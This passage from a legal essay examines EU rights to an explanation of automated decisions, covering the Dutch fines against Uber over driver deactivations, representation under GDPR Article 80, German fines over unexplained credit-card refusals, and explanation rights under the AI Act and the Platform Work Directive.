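| 22 July 2024 | 290 million euros | Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| 17 August 2026 | 824.99 million euros | Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement, and Uber told drivers too little about this |

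The 2023 fine, by far the smallest, concerned how drivers submit a request, which is the first step in getting an explanation. In the driver app, they had to go through "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry" to reach the request form. They could then log in or continue without an account. Uber pointed out that drivers use the app's menus every day and that no rule limits the number of clicks. The authority objected to the number of steps combined with their names, since few people looking for their data would open "Legal concerns". It considered the problem solved from 17 February 2022, when Uber introduced a privacy centre in the app.

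Drivers who did find the form received their data as CSV files, which use commas to separate values. In France and the Netherlands, where the comma is also the decimal sign, the file may open as an unreadable block of text. The authority objected only to the lack of instructions, not to the format. The notes explaining what the values meant were in English. Uber argued that French drivers could read them because their licensing exam tests English at the basic A2 level. The authority answered that a driver can do badly in English and still pass, and that A2 would not be enough anyway.

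A CSV file with clear instructions in the driver's language should satisfy both the authority and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which objected to Uber's PDF files.

### Deactivation without a human

The 2026 decision covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or for customer ratings that were too low, and deactivated them permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together. To detect fraud, the software checked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. An average rating below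 4.5 out of 5 could formerly lead to exclusion from the platform, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' earlier *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024).

In the Amsterdam appeal, Uber had lost because it could not show that its employees' review was more than symbolic. In the French drivers' case, the Dutch authority went further and found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". It also treated temporary deactivation as a significant effect, because a blocked driver cannot earn through Uber.

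Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. That is a weak answer for a driver who is blocked over a busy weekend, and the right to contest may not help him in time. Article 12(3) of the GDPR generally gives a controller a month to respond to a request under Articles 15 to 22, so a driver suspended for three days may receive his answer long after he has lost the income. Only a check before the block, or within hours of it, would have protected him.

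Uber disputes the more serious finding altogether. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it has human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, which overstates the amount per affected person because the 126 leaves out the other years and everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. GDPR fines also depend on the company's size. PPC Land (2026) calculates that this fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly 44.5 billion euros, below the legal maximum of 4%. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

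Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. It is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. In an updated report for the news service MLex, Newman (2026) expected the appeals to take several years, so the courts may still reduce or overturn the fine.

### What the fine decided about contesting and explaining

The EDPB's notice gives Articles 22 and 13 as the legal basis of the fine. It reports a breach of the prohibition on solely automated decisions and a failure to inform drivers about them. It reports no separate breach of the right to contest and does not mention Article 15, on which the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation in C-203/22.

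The silence about contesting makes sense if Uber had no valid exception. A company that may not automate a decision cannot make it lawful by offering a good appeal procedure afterwards. The obvious exception for Uber would have been its contracts with the drivers. The compliance firm Kaamel notes in *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) that the authority's announcement does not state whether Uber relied on any exception or how the authority assessed one.

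If the contract exception can never cover closing a worker's account, other companies need a person to decide each case. If it can, and Uber only lacked the safeguards, they could leave the decision to software and offer a better way to contest it. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, seemed to favour the first reading when she said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". But a press statement is weak support for a legal rule, and the appeal may produce a clearer answer.

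The part about information is closer to the argument over explanations. Mark Schenkel, a spokesman for the authority, said that Uber had given drivers too little information about the reasons for the deactivations, which prevented them from properly understanding and challenging the decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). The Court of Justice drew the same link between information and the ability to challenge a decision in C-203/22, and the authority has now used it to justify a fine.

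It does not fit Article 13 very well, because Uber has to give that notice when it collects a driver's data, often years before it blocks him. At that point Uber could have warned drivers that software would block anyone whose rating fell below a certain level, but it could not have told one of them which trip looked like a detour. Schenkel may have meant reasons in the general sense, or the authority may think that Article 13 requires more once a decision exists. The first is more likely, and on that reading Uber was fined for withholding a system-level explanation that drivers needed to contest decisions, and the fine does not establish a duty to send every blocked driver his own reasons.

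Even after the fine, drivers would have to contest any decision with Uber itself. The authority can order a company to change its practices and can fine it, but the money goes to the Dutch state, and neither measure restores a driver's account or lost income. PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

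### Lawyers, parents and guardians

A driver may want someone else to write the letter contesting a decision. The GDPR gives the rights of access and contest to the data subject. It has no general rule on agents, but it does not forbid a data subject from using one. If people had to exercise these rights alone, the rights would be of little use to someone who is ill or does not speak the company's language.

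The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the right of access, finalised in 2023, accept that a third party can make a request for the data subject. They refer controllers to national law on powers of attorney because the GDPR does not regulate the matter. The controller may ask for proof of identity and of the authorisation if it has reason to. It needs to be careful, because giving a driver's trip records to an impostor is a data breach. But it also has to make access easy, so it should not demand a notarised document from a lawyer who has already sent a signed mandate, unless national law requires one.

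The guidelines cover access, including the explanation under Article 15, but not the right to contest. The same reasoning should apply to contesting a decision, since Article 22(3) does not mention agents either and the data subject needs more help to contest a decision than to request access. An agent can set out the driver's point of view and objections. The reviewer may still want to ask the driver what happened on a trip, and a sensible lawyer would let the driver answer.

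Leaving the question to national law means that results can differ between countries. Under German civil law, for example, the recipient of certain one-sided declarations can reject them promptly if an agent has not enclosed the original power of attorney. A German company might use this rule to reject a lawyer's e-mailed request for an explanation. The lawyer can send the document and start again, but the client loses time, which may matter most in a dispute over a blocked account or a flat.

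The guidelines allow requests through online services that send them for many people at once, but a controller need not return the data through a service it has reason to consider insecure. It can instead send the data directly to each person, who can then pass it on. This is inconvenient for an organisation that wants to compare hundreds of files, but it is not much of an obstacle.

Parents and guardians do not need a mandate, because they act under family or guardianship law. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern children, so cases should be rare, but a system can misjudge a person's age or decide about a family's benefits. According to the guidelines, the right of access belongs to the child, and whether a parent needs to exercise it depends on the child's maturity. The child's best interests come first, which can limit what a parent should receive. If a system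 refused a 16-year-old a service because of her health data, an explanation sent to her father might reveal a condition she had discussed only with a doctor.

When an adult cannot manage their own affairs, what a guardian can contest for them depends on the scope of the guardian's appointment. A guardian appointed by a court for financial matters can contest a refused loan but may have no authority over health insurance records, so the controller would be right to check.

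### Taking Article 80 apart

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a data subject authorise a non-profit body to act for them if the body is properly constituted under a member state's law, has public-interest objectives in its statutes, and is active in protecting people's data rights. LDH, which campaigns for human rights generally, could therefore act for the drivers. A law firm or commercial claims company does not qualify under Article 80(1), but it can still act as an ordinary agent where national law allows.

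The paragraph lists what the body may do for the data subject. It may complain to a supervisory authority (Article 77), take the authority to court (Article 78) and take the controller to court (Article 79). It may also claim compensation (Article 82) if national law provides for this. The list does not include the right of access or the right to contest a decision.

| Step | Who receives it | Can a representative body take it? |
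|---|---|---|
| Requesting the data and an explanation (Article 15) | The controller | Only as an agent under national law |
| Contesting the decision (Article 22(3)) | The controller | Only as an agent under national law |
| Complaining (Article 77) | The supervisory authority | Yes, with a mandate; without one if national law allows |
| Suing the authority or the controller (Articles 78 and 79) | A court | Yes, with a mandate; without one if national law allows |
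| Claiming compensation (Article 82) | A court | With a mandate, if national law allows; Article 80(2) does not cover it |

Article 80(1) probably doesn't stop a body such as LDH from requesting an explanation on someone's behalf. Its list could be read as exclusive, but then LDH could complain about a refusal to explain without being allowed to ask for the explanation, which would be odd. The article guarantees people a representative in procedures where national law might otherwise require a lawyer or the person's own presence. That doesn't imply that the GDPR removes the ordinary freedom to have someone else write a letter. The Board's guidelines support this view, since they treat requests by proxy as normal and refer to national law for the conditions.

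Because the Court of Justice placed the right to an explanation in Article 15, an organisation acting for 171 people must make 171 requests, each with an authorisation that satisfies the law of the relevant country. The controller can raise a different formal objection to each. According to its own *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), PersonalData.IO avoided this problem by giving drivers guides and tools to retrieve their own data. The drivers exercised their own right of access, and LDH then complained under Article 80.

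### Acting without a mandate

Article 80(2) also lets member states allow such bodies to complain or sue without a data subject's mandate if the bodies consider that processing has infringed people's rights. This is optional for member states, so a consumer organisation may have the power in one member state but not another.

The Court of Justice interpreted the paragraph in a dispute between Meta and the vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Facebook offered free games from other companies in its "App Center", and users who started a game agreed to let it collect their data and post in their name. The vzbv thought Facebook had not properly told users what would happen to their data. Meta argued that the vzbv couldn't sue because no user had asked it to.

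In its first judgment, C-319/20 of April 2022, the Court allowed German law to give the vzbv this power. The organisation did not have to name an affected person in advance or prove that anyone had suffered harm. It was enough that the processing could affect the rights of identifiable people, such as the users of the games. The Court also thought that such an action could protect people more effectively than one brought by an individual.

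Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked whether a missing explanation in a privacy notice infringes rights "as a result of the processing", as Article 80(2) requires. In July 2024, the Court of Justice held in C-757/22 that it does, even if the notice comes before the processing. A controller that collects data without properly telling people what the data is for and who will receive it infringes their right to information in the course of processing, and an organisation can sue over it. The German court decided for the vzbv in March 2025.

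The second judgment concerned the duties in Article 13(1) to give information about purposes and recipients, but its reasoning should also cover the duty in Article 13(2)(f) to disclose automated decisions and the logic involved. If so, a consumer organisation could sue a lender whose privacy notice does not mention that software refuses applications, without finding a refused applicant. It could also challenge the use of automated decisions itself, since the Court treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

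An organisation acting without a mandate could not obtain an explanation of an individual decision. The controller owes that explanation only to a person who asks for it under Article 15, so it breaches no duty if nobody has asked. Such organisations can therefore make companies explain their systems to everyone, but they need a particular customer's authority to find out why a system refused her.

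The *Representative Actions Directive* of 2020, which has applied since June 2023, gives organisations another route by requiring every member state to let approved bodies sue companies for breaches of certain EU laws, including the GDPR, that harm consumers. These bodies can ask a court to order redress such as compensation, and to stop a practice, for which they need no mandate. The directive would help someone who was refused a personal loan but not Uber drivers in a case against Uber, because a consumer is a person acting outside their trade or profession.

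Dutch law is broader, and WIE International relies on a provision of the Dutch civil code that allows foundations to sue for any group with similar interests. Its action over drivers' pay seeks compensation as well as an end to the practices. Uber can reply that, under recital 142 of the GDPR, a body may not be allowed to claim compensation without the data subject's mandate. The foundation can answer that the recital limits only what Article 80 permits, not national collective actions. Recitals are not binding, but Article 80(2) is, and it also omits compensation from the rights a body may exercise without a mandate.

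### Whether a representative may see a trade secret

If a lender claims that the weights in its scoring model are a trade secret, C-203/22 requires it to give them to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice did not say whether the customer's lawyer, or an expert employed by the organisation representing her, may see more than she does.

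There is a good argument for allowing it, since a statistician could check whether the weights match the lender's explanation. The lender mainly worries that the information will reach competitors or people who want to game the system, and a binding duty of confidentiality reduces that risk. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, the 2023 judgment it took its balancing procedure from, the Court mentioned that a court can forbid the parties to use disclosed data for anything except the case.

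The EU's *Trade Secrets Directive* of 2016 offers a model. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, a court may restrict who sees confidential documents, but at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers must have access. The directive does not apply directly to a dispute about an explanation, but it suggests that EU legislators were uneasy about showing evidence to a lawyer and not to anyone on the client's side.

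Suppose, for example, that software flags every trip more than 20% longer than the suggested route, and that Uber treats this threshold as secret. A lawyer who sees the threshold and the trip but may not discuss either with the driver cannot ask him why he took the longer route. If the driver knows which trip was flagged, he can explain, for instance, that the police had closed the bridge. The trip is his personal data, so he can be given its details while only the lawyer sees the threshold. This arrangement works well when the secret is a number in the model, unless the driver disputes that number.

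The Court of Justice rejected a more extreme arrangement in *GM* (C-159/21), a 2022 asylum case. Hungarian authorities had withdrawn a man's refugee status on secret security grounds. He and his adviser could see the secret material only with special permission, could not use it in court, and did not even learn the substance of the grounds. The Court held that this violated his rights of defence. A trade secret deserves less protection than state security, so a lender should not be able to satisfy its duty by showing everything to a client's lawyer without telling the client at least the gist.

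When an organisation brings many cases, an expert who has learned a credit agency's weights in one customer's case cannot forget them in the next, so the agency may reasonably fear that its formula will leak piece by piece. A court can address this by appointing an independent expert, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. The expert sees everything and reports to the court and both sides whether the explanation is true. This costs money and gives the customer's side less control over what the expert asks, but it is probably the best arrangement when an agency has serious grounds for secrecy.

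### What drivers gain and lose by acting together

A driver whose account is closed overnight cannot tell whether a person made the decision. If 171 drivers compare their files and find that most of their accounts were closed within seconds of a rating falling below the same level, they have good evidence that the closures were automated. PersonalData.IO relied on this kind of research when it described automated deactivation "without warning or any opportunity for them to appeal", and the Dutch authority later found the same lack of human involvement. Uber's statement that drivers can dispute suspensions describes its present policy, so it and PersonalData.IO's account may both be true.

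Collective action also helps people who do not know they have rights. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority were unaware of their right to human intervention. Collective action spreads the cost of lawyers and statisticians as well, and it can spare a driver who still works for Uber from confronting the company alone.

In exchange, the individual loses some control. The French drivers' second complaint, about data transfers, led to a fine of 290 million euros two years before the authority ruled on the deactivations that had cost them their income. The authority, not LDH, chose that order, and it had good legal reasons to pursue the transfers. But a driver who had joined to get his account back might have preferred a ruling on the deactivations first. Such delays should become rarer under an EU regulation that member states approved in November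 2025. From 2027, it will generally give authorities 15 months to investigate cross-border cases, with an extension for complex ones.

Drivers in the same group can also have conflicting interests. WIE International wants to stop the system that sets drivers' pay and make Uber destroy the data behind it. But slightly more than half of the drivers in its Dutch dataset did not earn less per hour after the change, and some of them may want to keep the system. Normally, drivers in the Netherlands are included in such an action unless they opt out, while those abroad are included only if they opt in. These rules protect drivers who know about the action.

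An outside investor who pays for the lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds creates another conflict. The investor may prefer a quick settlement to a judgment that forces a company to explain its system, because the investor earns nothing from an explanation. In claims for redress, the Representative Actions Directive bars funders from steering a case against consumers' interests or paying for one against a competitor, and a court can refuse permission to sue to an organisation that breaks these rules. The rules do not give investors a reason to fund cases about explanations, so those cases will mostly depend on donations, membership fees and public money.

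Companies also complain that organisations flood them and the authorities with requests. The GDPR allows companies and authorities to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. In January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in C-416/23 on the Austrian authority's refusal to deal with a man who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court held that the number of complaints alone did not justify a refusal and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. By that standard, 171 requests from 171 blocked drivers are not an abuse, even if the same organisation drafted them all.

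## Regulators' guidance and two German fines over unexplained refusals

An applicant who gets no proper answer from a bank can complain free of charge to a supervisory authority, so the authorities' view of what the bank should have told her matters. They published their common view in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) and revised it in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party that May, endorsed the guidelines, but they are not binding. The Berlin authority has since fined one financial company 300,000 euros, and the Hamburg authority has fined another 492,000 euros. Both companies had failed to explain why their software refused people credit cards.

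### What the guidelines expect

Under the guidelines, a controller should find simple ways to tell people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". It does not have to disclose the full algorithm or explain it in technical detail. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice took a similar view of formulas. But the controller cannot use complexity as an excuse, and the information it gives must be comprehensive enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision.

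The regulators' own example falls short of that standard. In it, a lender refuses a loan because of a credit score, then tells the applicant which main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it is relevant. These might include her answers on the application form, her previous account conduct and public insolvency records. The lender also tells her that it regularly tests its scoring methods and whom to contact if she wants it to reconsider. It could send the same letter to everyone it refuses, so the applicant would learn that arrears count against people, but not whether the lender had found any on her file.

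An annex of good practices goes a little further and suggests that controllers explain how they build a profile and how they use it for a decision about the person concerned. But these are only recommendations, and a controller could follow most of them with a standard text.

In the Article 29 Working Party's loan example, a lender that relies on a score must be able to explain it, even if a credit agency calculated it. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the Court of Justice assumed that a bank would generally not have this information and made the agency answerable instead. The regulators' approach is more convenient for the applicant, who can question the company that refused her, but it works only if the agency tells the lender enough to explain the score. The Working Party also accepted that a data broker might itself fall under Article 22, nearly six years before the Court held that a credit agency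 could.

Under the guidelines, a human reviewer should have the power to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much people are involved in the decision and at what stage. Such a record describes the process in general, so it would not have proved that Uber's staff in Kraków had studied a particular driver's trips, but it would have committed Uber to an account of their role before any driver went to court.

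Under the guidelines, a person who asks for human intervention after an automated decision should get a second, separate review. The reviewer must thoroughly assess all the data, including anything new that the person provides. As good practice, the regulators suggest that a controller include a link to an appeals process when it delivers the decision, with a named contact and an agreed time for the review, but they do not propose a number of days.

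The final guidelines kept the draft's statement that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand it. This is an exaggeration, since anyone can ask for a decision to be reviewed without fully understanding it. In a footnote, the regulators quoted a draft report by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, which made the same point about credit scoring. Under that report, people would be entitled to know the logic that led to a "yes" or a "no", because otherwise they could not effectively object or complain.

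The regulators were inconsistent about where in the GDPR this understanding was supposed to come from. In the passage on Article 22(3), they quoted recital 71, including its right to an explanation, and wrote that the controller must provide a simple way to exercise "these rights". That suggests that an explanation is one of the safeguards a controller owes, but they did not discuss how a recital could create such a duty.

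### A narrower reading in the same document

The Article 29 Working Party read Article 15(1)(h) narrowly, as concerning the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The Working Party said the controller should provide general information about the factors it takes into account and their weight "on an aggregate level". Its position had hardly changed in substance from the 2017 draft.

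The regulators thought this general information would also help people challenge decisions, but average weights can mislead someone who was refused for an unusual reason.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required aggregate weights, which matches this passage. It also required that drivers be able to understand the reasons for the decision, which matches the passage on Articles 13 and 14. The guidance therefore already contained the tension between explaining the system and explaining the individual decision before any driver sued.

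Since C-203/22, a controller that follows the guidelines' passage on Article 15 literally will probably tell people too little. The EDPB has not corrected the passage, and its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) includes an update to the Working Party's guidelines on fines but not to those on automated decisions. It also includes joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the GDPR and the EU's AI Act interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), a column from an association of privacy professionals, reported that these would deal with transparency and could be final by the end of 2026.

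The Board's newest text on Article 22 concerns the article's scope. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), finalised in September 2026, deal with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Board says it "cannot exclude" that a recommender system takes a decision under Article 22(1) when it chooses what to show a user, notably if the consequences can be serious. The 2018 guidelines had taken a similar position on targeted advertising. They treated most of it as harmless but gave the example of someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for expensive loans. A user in that position would have a right to an explanation, but she is unlikely to contest each advertisement and would have to object to the pattern instead, as with Uber's matching of rides.

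### Berlin: a good income and no reasons

The Berlin case began with an application for a credit card. According to the *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of the city's data protection authority (BlnBDI), the bank's system asked the applicant for personal details, his income and his occupation, combined these with information from outside sources, and refused him without giving any particular reason. He had a regular high income and a good SCHUFA score, so he doubted the result and asked the bank about it. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but would not tell him why it considered him a poor credit risk.

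The authority fined the bank 300,000 euros for breaching Article 15(1)(h), Article 22(3) in combination with the contract exception in Article 22(2)(a), and Article 5(1)(a), which requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. By citing the contract exception, the authority apparently accepted that the bank could automate such decisions. It objected to how little the customer could find out afterwards, whereas the Dutch authority later objected to Uber's automation itself.

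As part of its reasoning, the authority found that the customer could not meaningfully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. By saying "meaningfully", the authority avoided the guidelines' exaggeration, since it did not claim that he could not contest the refusal at all. He could have asked the bank to look again, and in a sense he did, but his only argument was that his finances were good.

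The Berlin authority also stated that data subjects are entitled to an explanation of the decision reached after a corresponding assessment. This wording comes from the German version of recital 71, but the authority cited only articles and presented the entitlement as something the GDPR provides. It seems to have treated the explanation as one of the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Court of Justice later left open whether it is one. The authority gave no argument for its reading, and no court examined it because the bank accepted the fine.

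According to the BlnBDI, a bank must tell a refused applicant the decisive reasons, including specific information about the data it used, the factors in the decision, and the criteria for refusal as they applied to the individual case. If the bank had refused this customer because an outside source listed an unpaid phone bill under his name, a sufficient answer would have identified the source and the bill, and explained that the system refuses applicants with a recent unpaid bill regardless of income. He could then have replied that the bill belonged to the previous tenant of his flat. With the standard letter in the 2018 guidelines, he would have learned only that the bank looks at payment history, and would have had no reason to think that his own was the problem.

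### Hamburg: several refusals and a larger fine

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately fulfil its duties to inform them and give them access. The authority announced the fine in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a review of its fines in the first nine months of the year.

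The customers had asked for a justification, and the authority assessed the company's answers under the rules on information and access. This helps people who do not know the GDPR, because asking why they were refused is apparently enough, even if they never mention Article 15.

The announcement cites no articles, but it uses the wording of Article 15(1)(h) to describe the duty to provide meaningful information about the logic involved in response to an access request. It does not mention contesting, describe the company's answers or set out what they should have contained. The best indication of what was required is a remark by Thomas Fuchs, the head of the authority, that a company whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way. "Main reasons" suggests an explanation of the individual decision, because a general description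 of a scoring system contains no reasons for refusing a particular person. By that standard, the answer about the unpaid phone bill would probably be sufficient in Hamburg too, but the evidence is a press statement, not a published decision.

| | Berlin, 2023 | Hamburg, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Breached | Not cited by number, but its wording describes the duty |
| Article 22(3) | Breached | Not mentioned |
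| Reasons for the individual decision | Expressly required | Probably required, judging by Fuchs's remark |
| Ability to contest | The customer could not meaningfully contest the refusal | Not mentioned |

The difference may stem more from the form of the two texts than from the law, since a short announcement leaves out much of the reasoning. Timing may also explain it. The Berlin authority acted more than a year before C-203/22, so it had a reason to cite every provision that supported a duty to explain. By September 2025, the Court had settled that Article 15 was enough to require an explanation, and an authority no longer needed Article 22(3) to justify a fine.

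### What the fines punished

Both authorities were concerned with how the companies had organised their answers. In setting its fine, the BlnBDI took into account the bank's high turnover and the fact that it had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. Fuchs, commenting on the year's fines in general, called for a noticeable penalty when companies systematically fail to answer such requests properly.

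Both authorities reduced their fines because the companies had cooperated and improved their processes, and the Hamburg company also accepted its fine. These improvements may have helped future applicants more than the fines did. The amounts are a poor guide to which breach was worse, because neither authority published the company's turnover.

Neither authority reported that a refusal was wrong or that any applicant eventually received a card. A bank can breach its duty to explain a refusal even if the refusal was justified. That seems right, because an applicant cannot know whether the bank judged her correctly until she sees its reasons.

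All the customers in these cases had good credit, as did CK in Vienna, probably because a refusal surprises people with good credit and they ask about it. Someone with a modest income and an old debt is more likely to accept a refusal as deserved, although the software may have relied on a debt she repaid years ago. If authorities act only on complaints, they will mostly hear from people who already have good evidence that something went wrong.

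Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because they seldom know how they compare with the other candidates. According to the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer relying on the contract exception to do this would have to give rejected candidates the safeguards in Article 22(3), and the candidates could ask for an explanation under Article 15. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. Authorities that volunteer will examine how employers using candidate-screening tools comply with the rules on solely automated decisions and the related right of access. They can do this even if no rejected candidate suspects that software was involved.

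## Explicit explanation rights for AI, platform work and consumer credit

If software ranks job applicants but a recruiter genuinely chooses among them, the rejection is not solely automated. On the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading of Article 15, a rejected candidate has no right to an explanation. The AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and the Consumer Credit Directive help some people in this position. Each includes a right to an explanation in its binding text and also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The EU adopted them between October 2023 and October 2024, shortly before the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR in C-203/22. Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the three laws about what the GDPR requires.

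### Who can ask for an explanation under the AI Act

The *AI Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) mostly works like product safety law. It places most duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and fewer on deployers, which use them. Article 86 is unusual because it gives a right to the person affected. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this right, which the European Parliament put forward in June 2023.

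The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the annex's areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. Essential services include credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. A system in one of these areas may not count as high-risk if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting files, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

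The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. The person must also believe that it adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this condition depends on her own view, a rejected candidate who suspects discrimination should not have to prove it before asking for an explanation that might reveal it.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) defend limiting that right to adverse decisions. They give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses one, they argue, the caller is no worse off than if the operator had not used it, so accuracy matters more than an explanation. That is true only if the operator listens as carefully as before. An operator who relies on the software may miss a case she would once have noticed, and the caller's family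 would then have good reason to ask what part the software played.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a decision to be based "solely" on a system's output. A recruiter who reads the applications that the software ranked highest has decided on the basis of its output, even if she then chooses freely among them. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which suggests that a slight influence is not enough. Courts may therefore have to decide how much influence is required. German courts have disagreed on a similar question, namely when a bank "draws strongly" on a SCHUFA score.

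### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter sees only the 50 whom the software ranked highest. The deployer should tell a candidate ranked 400th that no person read her application, and explain what counted against her, such as a two-year gap in her employment.

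The Parliament's draft was more specific about the second part, referring to the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The final wording is vaguer but broader in one respect. If the software recommended a candidate and the recruiter rejected her for lack of experience, that reason is surely a main element of the decision, although it is not a parameter of the software.

Dirutigliano and Baldini would have an explanation include the data that significantly influenced the decision, the role of the key features, the standards that the deployer applied, and an account of causes. A lender can say that a missed payment caused a low score, because it can run the model again without the missed payment, and an applicant needs to know this to check the decision. But the lender usually cannot say that missed payments cause people to default, because the model has learned only that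 the two tend to occur together. An applicant might use the lack of a causal link to argue that the rule is unfair.

They also criticise the act for making only the deployer responsible for the explanation, although the provider knows most about how the system works. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, but the act does not clearly require providers to help a deployer answer a particular person. A small employer would have to negotiate such help in its contract with a large software company.

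Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to contest the decision. A candidate who finds an error in her ranking needs another law to challenge it, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination. If the deployer breaks the AI Act, she can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, which normally checks product safety. The act's list of breaches with fixed maximum fines does not include Article 86, so penalties depend on national law. Dirutigliano and Baldini consider the right largely symbolic without better enforcement.

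*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, is more optimistic. It proposes a two-step process in which people first ask for an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach. The explanation would therefore have to show why the system reached its result and also, for instance, whether a person had effectively supervised it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. These are sensible proposals, but Article 86 requires neither, and it would be hard to add them through guidelines. BEUC suggests changing the law if guidelines prove insufficient.

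### When another law already gives the right

Under Article 86(3) of the AI Act, the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide for it elsewhere. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Dirutigliano and Baldini think the two laws are meant to complement each other. The words "to the extent" allow for both views. If a bank's software refuses a loan without human involvement, the customer can get an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR and does not need Article 86 for the same information. If a loan officer makes the decision after looking at the software's assessment, Article 15 may not entitle her to an explanation, but Article 86 can.

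According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 lingers "in the shadow" of the GDPR's equivalent right, which may limit the article's practical impact. The new directives on platform work and consumer credit may reduce that impact further, because they also contain rights to an explanation. Article 86 will probably matter most in recruitment, education, insurance and public services, where no comparable EU law covers decisions that a person makes with the help of software.

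### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but people can make little use of it before 2 December 2027 because of how the EU changed the act's timetable in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and kept the general application date of 2 August, which covers Article 86 in Chapter IX.

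But the amendment postponed the rules in Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). The European Commission explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed changes, that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 might "already apply" but would have no practical effect. The final law postpones the same parts of the act, so the explanation still holds.

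Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III, and a listing makes a system high-risk only through the postponed rules. A claimant would therefore have a weak argument in replying that Annex III already exists and that Article 86 refers to systems "listed" there.

Some people will have to wait longer than December 2027 for a right to an explanation under the act. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers operators, including deployers, so it seems to release deployers from Article 86 too. The recitals to the amending regulation, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), extend the exemption to new units of the same type and model. An employer that buys an old screening program years from now might therefore not have to give rejected candidates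 an explanation under the act, while a competitor using a redesigned program would. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, which Future of Privacy Forum puts in August 2030.

### Reasons and review for platform workers

The *Platform Work Directive* (Directive 2024/2831) goes much further. It covers people who work through digital platforms such as Uber, including many who are self-employed, and applies to automated systems that take or support decisions that significantly affect them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

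Article 11 entitles a worker to an explanation of any such decision without undue delay, orally or in writing. The platform must also provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker. If a platform suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect.

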